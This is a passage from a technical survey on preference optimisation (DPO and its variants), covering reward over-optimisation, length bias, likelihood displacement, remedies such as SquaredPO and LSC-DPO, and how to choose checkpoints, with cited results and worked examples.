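IPO is no safer in this respect, because it limits the margin between rated responses rather than the KL. Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a single optimal policy when the data cover every response the policy can produce, but they also give a three-response example with infinitely many optimal policies. For instance, suppose the reference is uniform, β is 1, and the first response is always preferred to the second. Any policy that makes the first response 1.65 times as likely as the second is then optimal, whether the unrated third response has a probability of 0.33 or 0.9.

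Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the built-in regularisation of direct methods weakens as the policy drifts. For small margins, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − β·m/2 + β²·m²/8

The middle term widens the margin and the last term restrains it. If the pairs were fresh samples from the policy, the average gradient of the last term would point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so DPO would have a real KL penalty. With fixed pairs, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference. Further away, the last term restrains the policy only on the kinds of response in the dataset and can push probability towards other kinds.

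### When the data can't distinguish two rewards

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when the data cover few responses, in both RLHF and DPO. Their example has four responses: a safe one with a true value of 0.5, a rare good one worth 1, and a rare bad one and a common bad one, both worth 0. A small dataset may well contain neither of the rare responses. In that case, the true reward function and one that swaps the values of the rare responses fit the data equally well.

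The table shows what happens if training settles on the wrong one. It includes χPO, Huang and colleagues' modification of DPO. χPO replaces log ρ in the margin with ρ + log ρ, where ρ is the ratio of policy to reference probability. This adds a χ² term that penalises very large ratios much more heavily.

| | Safe | Rare good | Rare bad | Common bad | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
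| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

With a moderate β, DPO takes probability mainly from the common bad response and divides it about equally between the safe response and the rare bad one. The true value rises slightly, because the safe response gains probability and moving the rest from one worthless response to another has no effect. With a small β, DPO moves nearly all the probability to the rare bad response. No choice of β brings DPO up to χPO's 0.36 here. An RLHF policy trained against the same wrong rewards would have the same optimum as DPO, so the lack of a separate reward model doesn't cause this failure. The example assumes that training picks the wrong reward function; with the right one, a small β would be an advantage.

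### Longer answers

Length is the clearest case of DPO extending a pattern beyond its data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's assistant conversations and on the Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, with 80 tokens against 76 for the conversations and 38 against 35 for the summaries. The DPO models still wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller β made the answers longer.

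Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers, but had little or no correlation with implicit reward on responses from the dataset. A developer who checked only the preference data would have missed this length bias.

Park and colleagues corrected for length by subtracting α points from the reward for each token. Following this through the DPO derivation gives

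−log σ(β·m + α·(length of preferred − length of rejected))

If α is 0.05 and the preferred response is ten tokens longer, the extra term is 0.5. At the start of training, this reduces the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.38. If the preferred response is ten tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

The correction made answers much shorter. On the conversations, with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of its answers within the first 10% of an epoch and reached its highest win rate there. With the correction, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs and ended higher, at less than 40% of the KL. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO peaks early because it quickly exploits GPT-4's preference for long answers and then fails to learn anything subtler.

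Rafailov and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tested the correction on Reddit summaries across a range of KL budgets. The win rate still peaked and fell, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. At low KL, the corrected model also did worse than ordinary DPO. Length may therefore explain the early peak on the conversations at one value of β, but it may not be the only thing that DPO over-optimises. The judge's bias towards long answers is unlikely to have caused the fall in win rate, because it would tend to hide a decline while answers are getting longer.

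The 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward depended more on length than those of the larger models. At every model size, the implicit reward also depended more on length when the KL budget was small. The team hypothesises that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on simple features first. DPO's optimisation may also contribute. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the optimisation itself is sensitive to length, and reports that correcting for this shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

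### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Rafailov and colleagues also found the hump for DPO and SLiC with the Gemma2-2b model on Anthropic's conversations, so the effect isn't specific to Pythia or to summaries. In the original summarisation study, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the summaries, so the win rate could have fallen because GPT-4's preferences differ from people's. Nguyen and colleagues ruled out this explanation in 2025 by repeating the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and using a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results.

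With β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell. Neither correcting for length nor adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss prevented the fall, but χPO and the team's own method did. The team's method multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of policy to reference probability for both responses, up to a cap. If both probabilities have fallen to a tenth of their original values, the pair's weight falls to a hundredth. As training lowered the probabilities of the responses in the data, more and more pairs stopped contributing, and the policy settled at about 30 nats. The weighting therefore acts like early stopping without a validation set.

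Preventing the decline didn't always produce a better model. Nguyen and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's conversations with β = 0.05 and measured win rates against the preferred responses in the data.

| Win rate on Anthropic's conversations | Judged by a reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% |
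| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| Weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

χPO, which resisted over-optimisation on the summaries, did slightly worse than plain DPO here according to both judges. The length-corrected model came second according to the reward model and last according to GPT-4. A developer choosing between it and plain DPO would reach opposite conclusions depending on the judge.

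## Why preferred answers lose probability during DPO

When DPO moves probability to responses that nobody rated, some of it comes from the preferred responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the training loss falls. Both can fall because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the responses in each pair.

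### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one pair with margin m, a step of gradient descent moves the model's weights in the direction

β · σ(−β·m) · [gradient of log π(y_w|x) − gradient of log π(y_l|x)]

Following the first gradient raises the probability of the preferred response y_w, and subtracting the second lowers the probability of the rejected response y_l. The reference model affects only the weight σ(−β·m), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the margin m grows. This hypothetical run uses β = 0.1.

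| | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Later | −42 | −54 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| End | −50 | −82 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

By the end, the loss has fallen by 93%, but the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. A policy with log-probabilities of −30 for the preferred response and −62 for the rejected one would have the same margin, loss and weight. The shrinking weight scales down the gradient terms for both responses equally, so it limits drift without preventing the preferred response from losing probability.

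### How the push on one response moves the other

Both pushes change the same weights, so each affects both responses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out the combined effect for very small steps. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Under DPO, up to a shared positive factor,

change in log π(y_w) = |s_w|² − s_w·s_l

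change in log π(y_l) = s_w·s_l − |s_l|²

Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their dot product is 1.6. The log-probability of the preferred response changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and that of the rejected response by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin grows by 1.8, while both responses lose probability.

Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response loses probability whenever the length of s_l times the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds the length of s_w. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and s_l to be longer than s_w. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients usually pointed in similar directions.

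Training on other pairs in the dataset can also lower a preferred response's probability. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended, but it also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many preferred responses had lost probability. Under the paper's theorem, which leaves out such influences between responses, a response gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts, so the researchers attribute the losses partly to correlations in meaning between responses.

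### Training "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen with a single pair of one-token responses. Each prompt was a statement, and the model used one token to indicate whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

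| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

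The team calls displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability. The preferred response's probability fell similarly without supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

Preferred answers can lose probability because of how a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, the unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two unembeddings share, such as the idea of denial.

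For example, suppose the first number in each unembedding vector represents denial and the second represents how well the token works as a direct reply. Let No be (2, 1), Never (3, −1) and Yes (−2, 2). No minus Never is (−1, 2), so moving h one unit along this vector changes No's score by 0, Never's by −5 and Yes's by +6. If the probabilities start at 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes, moving h half a unit changes them to 0.30, 0.001 and 0.70. The margin has grown by 2.5, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Razin and colleagues also let the unembeddings change in their full analysis, which adds further terms. Among tokens outside the pair, those whose unembeddings align best with the pair's difference still gain the most.

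### Similar answers and the CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces as it reads through the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The formula is the negative of Chen and colleagues' expression for the preferred response, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. It takes much less computation because it needs only one pass through the data and no training.

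To test the score, the team used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in higher-scoring subsets and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring one. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the loss.

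The score also depends on length. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. Discarding high-scoring pairs would therefore tend to keep pairs with a longer preferred response, which could worsen DPO's tendency to lengthen answers, so the team adjusted the score for length before using it as a filter.

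### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The filter mattered most in an experiment on safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

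On the training prompts, DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly favoured one refusal over a similar one, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Probability then moved from refusals to answers that complied with the request. The data did not reward helpfulness, so the drop in refusals did not reflect a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

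Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept, so filtering this way means discarding at least 85% of the pairs. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score highest, so in this case a developer could probably get much of the benefit by removing those pairs, without computing embeddings.

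### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers a different explanation, based on the softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The table shows a step of size 1 on four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
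|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises A's by 0.10, nearly all of it taken from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down A, the most likely token, raises all the others instead.

In many DPO datasets, people or other models wrote the responses, so both responses in a pair are unlikely under the policy and the downward push acts on tokens like D. Probability moves to the outputs the policy already favoured, which may make it repeat phrases. None of the responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked during DPO gained probability, and longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the fall worse. With on-policy data, the rejected responses are more likely to begin with, so squeezing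 should be weaker. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason why DPO often works better on such data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) connects squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives". For such pairs, the loss is already small, but the push on the rejected response can remain large and noisy.

Razin and colleagues point out that earlier theories of displacement, including this one, cover only simpler settings such as linear models. This is a serious limitation, because in a linear model with separate weights for each token, DPO on a single pair can't lower the preferred token's probability. Suppose B is preferred to D. The push towards B adds 1 to B's score and subtracts each token's current probability from that token's score. The push away from D adds those probabilities back and subtracts 1 from D's score. The probabilities cancel, leaving +1 for B and −1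 for D, so B's probability must rise. In the example it rises from 0.20 to 0.41.

The cancellation is exact only while the two responses share the same preceding text. After the first differing token, the pushes act in different contexts and squeezing can return. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training, with both pushes and many tokens, is more complicated than the case their proof covers, and they see Razin and colleagues' conclusions as consistent with their own.

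Similarity still seems a better explanation than squeezing for the "No" over "Never" runs. Squeezing moves probability to the most likely token other than the rejected one. In OLMo-1B that token was "No", but its probability fell from 0.85 to 0.01. The refusal experiment also used responses the models had written themselves, so squeezing should have been weak there. Squeezing seems a better explanation for long runs on a fixed dataset, in which nearly all the tracked responses lose probability together.

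### Why some fall is to be expected

A fall in preferred probability doesn't always mean that the policy is getting worse. Suppose that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the change in log-probability is

average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This can't be positive, so any policy that differs from the reference must make the reference's own responses less likely on average. The divergence here runs from reference to policy, the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. If the divergence is K and the average margin is M, the log-probability of the preferred responses changes by M/2 − K on average, and that of the rejected ones by −M/2 − K. With a margin of 10 and a divergence of 8, the changes are −3 and −13. A fall in the log-probability of the preferred responses then reflects how far the policy has moved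 from the reference. The same reasoning applies approximately when supervised fine-tuning has just taught the reference model to produce the preferred responses.

The earlier three-response example shows that such a fall can be harmless. B has the highest true value, but the reward model scores C above it, so the optimal policy for those scores at β = 1 lowers B's probability from 0.300 to 0.292. The average true value still rises from 0.40 to 0.56, because most of the probability C gains comes from A, which has a true value of 0. Razin and colleagues also think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has improved many models. But the formula gives only the average size of the fall, so it would hold equally for a policy that had moved to better answers and for one that had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

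### Changing the balance between the two pushes

Data filtering leaves the DPO loss as it is. Most other remedies strengthen the push on the preferred response or weaken the push on the rejected one. Chen and colleagues show how far the balance must shift. The preferred response holds steady or rises, and the rejected one holds steady or falls, if the ratio of the two weights lies between

cosine · |s_l| / |s_w| and |s_l| / (cosine · |s_w|)

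In the earlier example, with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the ratio must be between 1.6 and 2.5, but DPO's ratio is always 1.

The simplest change is to add a likelihood term, −λ·log π(y_w|x), to the loss, which adds a constant λ to the weight on the preferred response's gradient. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the preferred and rejected responses start with weights of 0.06 and 0.05, a ratio of 1.2, which is too low to stop the fall. Once the margin reaches 30, DPO's own weight has fallen to 0.0047, so the ratio is 3.1, and both responses become more likely if the gradients haven't changed. A fixed λ can therefore be too weak early in a run and too strong later. Chen and colleagues found that CPO, a loss with such a term, often raised the probability of both responses.

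DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty is λ times the fall in log-probability. In the invented run at the start of this section, the preferred response lost 10 nats and the margin reached 30. With λ = 5, the adjusted margin is 30 − 50 = −20, and the loss is 2.13 instead of 0.049. The penalty discourages the model from widening the margin by making both responses less likely, but it gives developers another coefficient to tune.

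*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weakens the push against the rejected response by multiplying its log ratio by a number f between 0 and 1. For a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback's test set, the gradients of the two responses pointed in partly the same direction in 71.4% of pairs, so pushing the rejected response down tended to lower the preferred one too. Some pairs were almost identical, including one in which both answers were "Female." Under DPO, identical responses produce no update because the two pushes cancel, whereas DPO-Shift makes the shared answer more likely. A smaller f protects the preferred responses more but reduces their margin over the rejected ones, so the researchers recommend keeping f close to 1.

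Chen and colleagues adjust the balance during the run with a method called reward calibration. It measures the lengths of the two gradients and sets the ratio of the weights to |s_l|/|s_w|, the middle of the permitted range on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this ratio is 2, and the probability of the preferred response rises while that of the rejected one falls. To save time, the method measures gradients only in the model's last layers and smooths them over recent steps.

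Calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 with Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral-7B gain overstates the usual benefit because the uncalibrated runs had apparently failed. In those runs, DPO and another loss, DDRO, had identical scores on three of the benchmarks, including 22.7% on ARC, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

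Weakening the push on rejected responses may also make DPO perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push contributes to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on such inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser rather than weakening the push. It traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and recommends a training method that favours flatter regions, much as the gradient penalty does in RLHF.

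### SquaredPO: raising β as probability falls

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. They prove that the same DPO loss follows whether the penalty covers every possible response or only those in the data. Each response contributes ρ·log ρ to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability, where ρ is the ratio of its policy probability to its reference probability. This contribution is lowest at ρ ≈ 0.37, not at ρ = 1, where the two probabilities are equal. If the penalty covers only the responses in the data, the optimal policy therefore reduces each of them to about 37% of its reference probability or less, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward.

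Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces ρ·log ρ with (log ρ)²/2, which is lowest at ρ = 1. For one pair, the new loss is

−log σ(β·log(ρ_w)/ρ_w − β·log(ρ_l)/ρ_l)

This is DPO with a separate coefficient, β/ρ, for each response. If a response becomes ten times less likely than under the reference model, its coefficient becomes ten times larger, so the loss penalises a further fall in the preferred response's probability more heavily. A lowest point at 1 or above is necessary to rule out this kind of displacement, but the researchers haven't proved that it is sufficient.

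When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs, preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the falls rarely continued. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 10.91% fell again in the second under SquaredPO, compared with 99.99% under DPO. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 25.56% under SquaredPO and 93.72% under DPO.

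| Win rate against the starting model | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| After 2 epochs | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| After 4 epochs | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline, but its summaries were hardly better than the starting model's after any number of epochs. Stopping DPO after one epoch would have produced summaries at least as good as SquaredPO's.

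The comparison may also favour SquaredPO, because the team used β = 0.01 for all three losses, which constrains them differently. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability, SquaredPO's loss reaches 0.01 once the rejected response is 100 times less likely, a fall of 4.6 nats. DPO's loss reaches 0.01 only after a fall of 460 nats. With a larger β, DPO might have drifted and declined less too.

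### LSC-DPO: lowering β as the margin grows

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, are concerned with the shrinking weight σ(−β·m), which they call the learning signal. Their method holds the signal near a target by adjusting β after each batch:

β_new = β · exp(−η · (β·m − z\*))

Here m is the batch's average margin, η sets the speed of adjustment and z\* is the target for β·m. The main experiments used a z\* of 0.4, which corresponds to a signal of σ(−0.4) = 0.40. Suppose β is 0.01, the margin is 60 and η is 0.5. The scaled margin, 0.6, is above the target, so β falls to 0.01 × exp(−0.1) = 0.009. If the margin stayed at 60, β would settle at 0.4/60, or 0.0067. The control begins only after the signal drops below a set threshold, and it is stable near the target if η·z\* is less than 2.

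Keeping the signal high doesn't always make the push stronger, because the gradient also multiplies the signal by β. At a margin of 100, DPO with β fixed at 0.01 has a push of 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. LSC-DPO would have lowered β to 0.004, so its push is 0.004 × 0.40 = 0.0016. LSC-DPO pushes harder only above a margin of about 280. This fits the team's measurements, in which the average gradient norm after the control began was 73 for LSC-DPO and 90 for DPO.

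On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Predetermined schedules for β reached at most 20.3% with the Llama model, so adjusting β in response to the margin seems to help. The starting value of β still mattered. When it was 0.8 instead of 0.01, LSC-DPO's win rate was 15.2% and DPO's was 6.6%.

LSC-DPO doesn't directly address displacement, because the margin it monitors can grow while both responses lose probability. It lowers β as the margin grows, whereas SquaredPO raises the coefficient of any response that becomes less likely. At very large margins, the shrinking weight on each pair would normally slow further updates. LSC-DPO removes this slowdown, which could allow more drift in a long training run.

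### Preferred-answer probability as a stopping signal

DPO already computes the probability of the preferred answer for every training pair, so monitoring it takes almost no extra computation, but it does not work well as a stopping signal on its own. In Pipano and colleagues' Llama run, many preferred responses had already lost a great deal of probability after the first epoch, when DPO's win rate was at its highest measured value. Of the responses whose probability fell in that epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability through all four epochs. A developer who stopped at the first fall would probably have stopped too early, and the curve had no later turning point to show when quality began to decline.

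A limit on how far the preferred answer's probability could fall would not have separated good runs from bad ones in Razin and colleagues' experiments. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of "yes". In Gemma-2B, "No" fell only from 0.65 to 0.44, but the opposite answer, "yes", gained. Any limit strict enough to stop the harmful Gemma run would also have stopped the harmless Llama run.

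Including the rejected responses makes the measure more useful. If the reference model wrote both responses in each pair, the average fall in log probability across preferred and rejected responses equals the KL divergence from reference to policy. A developer could therefore estimate drift from held-out pairs without sampling new text. Training pairs would give a biased estimate because the policy has adapted to them. The developer would still have to decide how much drift to allow, and the estimate fails if other models or people wrote the responses.

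A sudden or unusually large fall in the probability of preferred answers is a good reason to sample from the current checkpoint and see which answers have become more likely. In the refusal experiment, measuring the refusal rate on a few hundred prompts would have exposed the problem directly. Developers who add a likelihood term to the loss need such checks even more, because the term can keep the probability of preferred answers high while the policy's own answers get worse.

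## Choosing a DPO checkpoint when validation loss misleads

Practitioners usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, which for DPO means held-out preference pairs. Barla and colleagues tested this rule on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They ran DPO for several epochs on UltraFeedback and measured the win rate against the starting model after each epoch, using the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct as judge. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with higher win rates.

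Some researchers conclude that early stopping is "not an option" for DPO, because the loss is a poor guide and nobody can monitor the win rate during training. Their point about the loss is well supported, but they overlook that saved checkpoints can be judged after training.

### How the loss can rise while answers improve

The validation loss depends on how confident the policy is as well as on how many pairs it ranks correctly. Suppose it ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, with a scaled margin β·m of 1 for those and −1 for the other 30. The average loss is

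0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31 = 0.61

If further training triples every margin, the loss becomes

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.05 = 0.95

The loss has risen by more than half, although the policy ranks every pair as it did before. In this example the loss is lowest when the scaled margins are 0.85 and −0.85, because σ(0.85) is 70%, the share of pairs ranked correctly. At that point the policy's confidence matches its accuracy on the pairs, but there is no particular reason for the answers it generates to be at their best.

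The loss is also measured only on responses in the dataset, which helps explain why it did not predict the win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so those responses may be quite different from what the policy writes.

Supervised fine-tuning can have the same problem. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), choosing checkpoints by validation loss would have meant using step 600 for every training set. But two of the models did best on the paper's four benchmarks at step 1,396, after their validation loss had been rising for about 800 steps.

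### What it costs to judge saved checkpoints

Barla and colleagues report that generating and judging 805 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on an Nvidia GH200 GPU, or 1.25 hours on an older A100. An epoch of training took 3.61 hours, so evaluating once per epoch adds between 14% and 35% to the training time, depending on the GPU. These timings are for their own method, which runs several models at once, so plain DPO should take less time to evaluate. They also used this kind of selection, since they report results for each method at its best epoch.

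Using fewer prompts per evaluation makes it practical to evaluate checkpoints more often. Four evaluations with 200 prompts each require about as many comparisons as one with 805, but the standard error of a win rate near 50% rises from 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

Evaluating checkpoints takes many more resources for agents, which have to work through whole tasks, so *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement* ran only four checkpoints of its main model on all the benchmarks.

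Choosing a checkpoint after a run is also a different problem from deciding when to end it. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of validation criteria that doesn't deal with DPO, found that the metric developers care about was usually the best guide for choosing among saved checkpoints. A validation loss that matched the training loss generally worked better for ending a run automatically after several evaluations without improvement, probably because metrics such as accuracy are noisier and can stop a run too early. With DPO, the loss is misleading and the win rate is noisy, which is a good reason to let a short run finish and choose a checkpoint afterwards.

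### Published recipes

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting, but its answers kept improving with more training. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model scored 7.00 out of 10 with one epoch, and the final model, with three, scored 7.34. Their win rates on AlpacaEval were 86.1% and 90.6%. But if supervised fine-tuning had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

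The final scores are probably slightly too high, because the team used MT-Bench to compare models trained for different numbers of epochs and then reported MT-Bench as a main result. GPT-4 also rated the training data and graded both benchmarks, so any response habit it wrongly favours would have raised scores in both training and testing.

The same settings did not improve another model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an earlier family of models, includes a DPO run on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's β, learning rate, batch size and three epochs. The average benchmark score fell slightly, from 55.7 to 55.2. The starting model and benchmarks differed from Zephyr's, and either could explain the different outcome.

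The Tulu team had more success with length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. The β values therefore look much larger than in ordinary DPO. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a β of 5 has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.025.

| β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 55.7 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |
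| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |

At β = 5, training for one epoch produced a gain of 1.6 points, but training for three produced a drop of 2.3. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value restored a small gain. The learning rate, the number of epochs and β all limit how far the policy moves, so changing any of them will probably change which checkpoint is best.

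The best learning rate also depended on the data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ with one mixture of preference data and 3.2 points lower with another. The final models trained for one epoch, which for the 8-billion-parameter model meant about 271,000 pairs and 2,100 updates. Adding pairs with new prompts improved results, but making six times as many pairs from the same 64,000 prompts did not, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly.

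For *Olmo 3*, the institute also changed how it built the preference pairs, matching each response with a clearly worse one on the theory that the difference in quality matters more than the quality of either response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the research behind this change, tuned both β and the learning rate for DPO and evaluated the models on eleven benchmarks.

*GroupDPO* (2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model with a variant of DPO that learns from groups of eight responses. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks.

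| β | Likelihood term | Earlier checkpoint | Last checkpoint (step 1,139) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 38.2 (step 200) | 0.0 |
| 2 | yes | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
| 5 | yes | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 10 | yes | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | yes | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

With the likelihood term, the earlier checkpoints scored within 0.6 points of one another, whereas the last checkpoints differed by up to 3.9 points. Picking a good checkpoint therefore made the choice of β matter much less. Some of the advantage may be luck, if the researchers picked the earlier checkpoints for their scores. At β = 15, two checkpoints only 39 updates apart differed by 1.5 points, so differences of that size may mean little.

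In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta restrained DPO with a β of 0.1, a likelihood term for the preferred response with a weight of 0.2, and a loss that left out formatting tokens. It also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, which reduces dependence on any single run. DPO took fewer updates than supervised fine-tuning. The team suspected that this was why DPO on short texts did not harm the model's performance on long ones.

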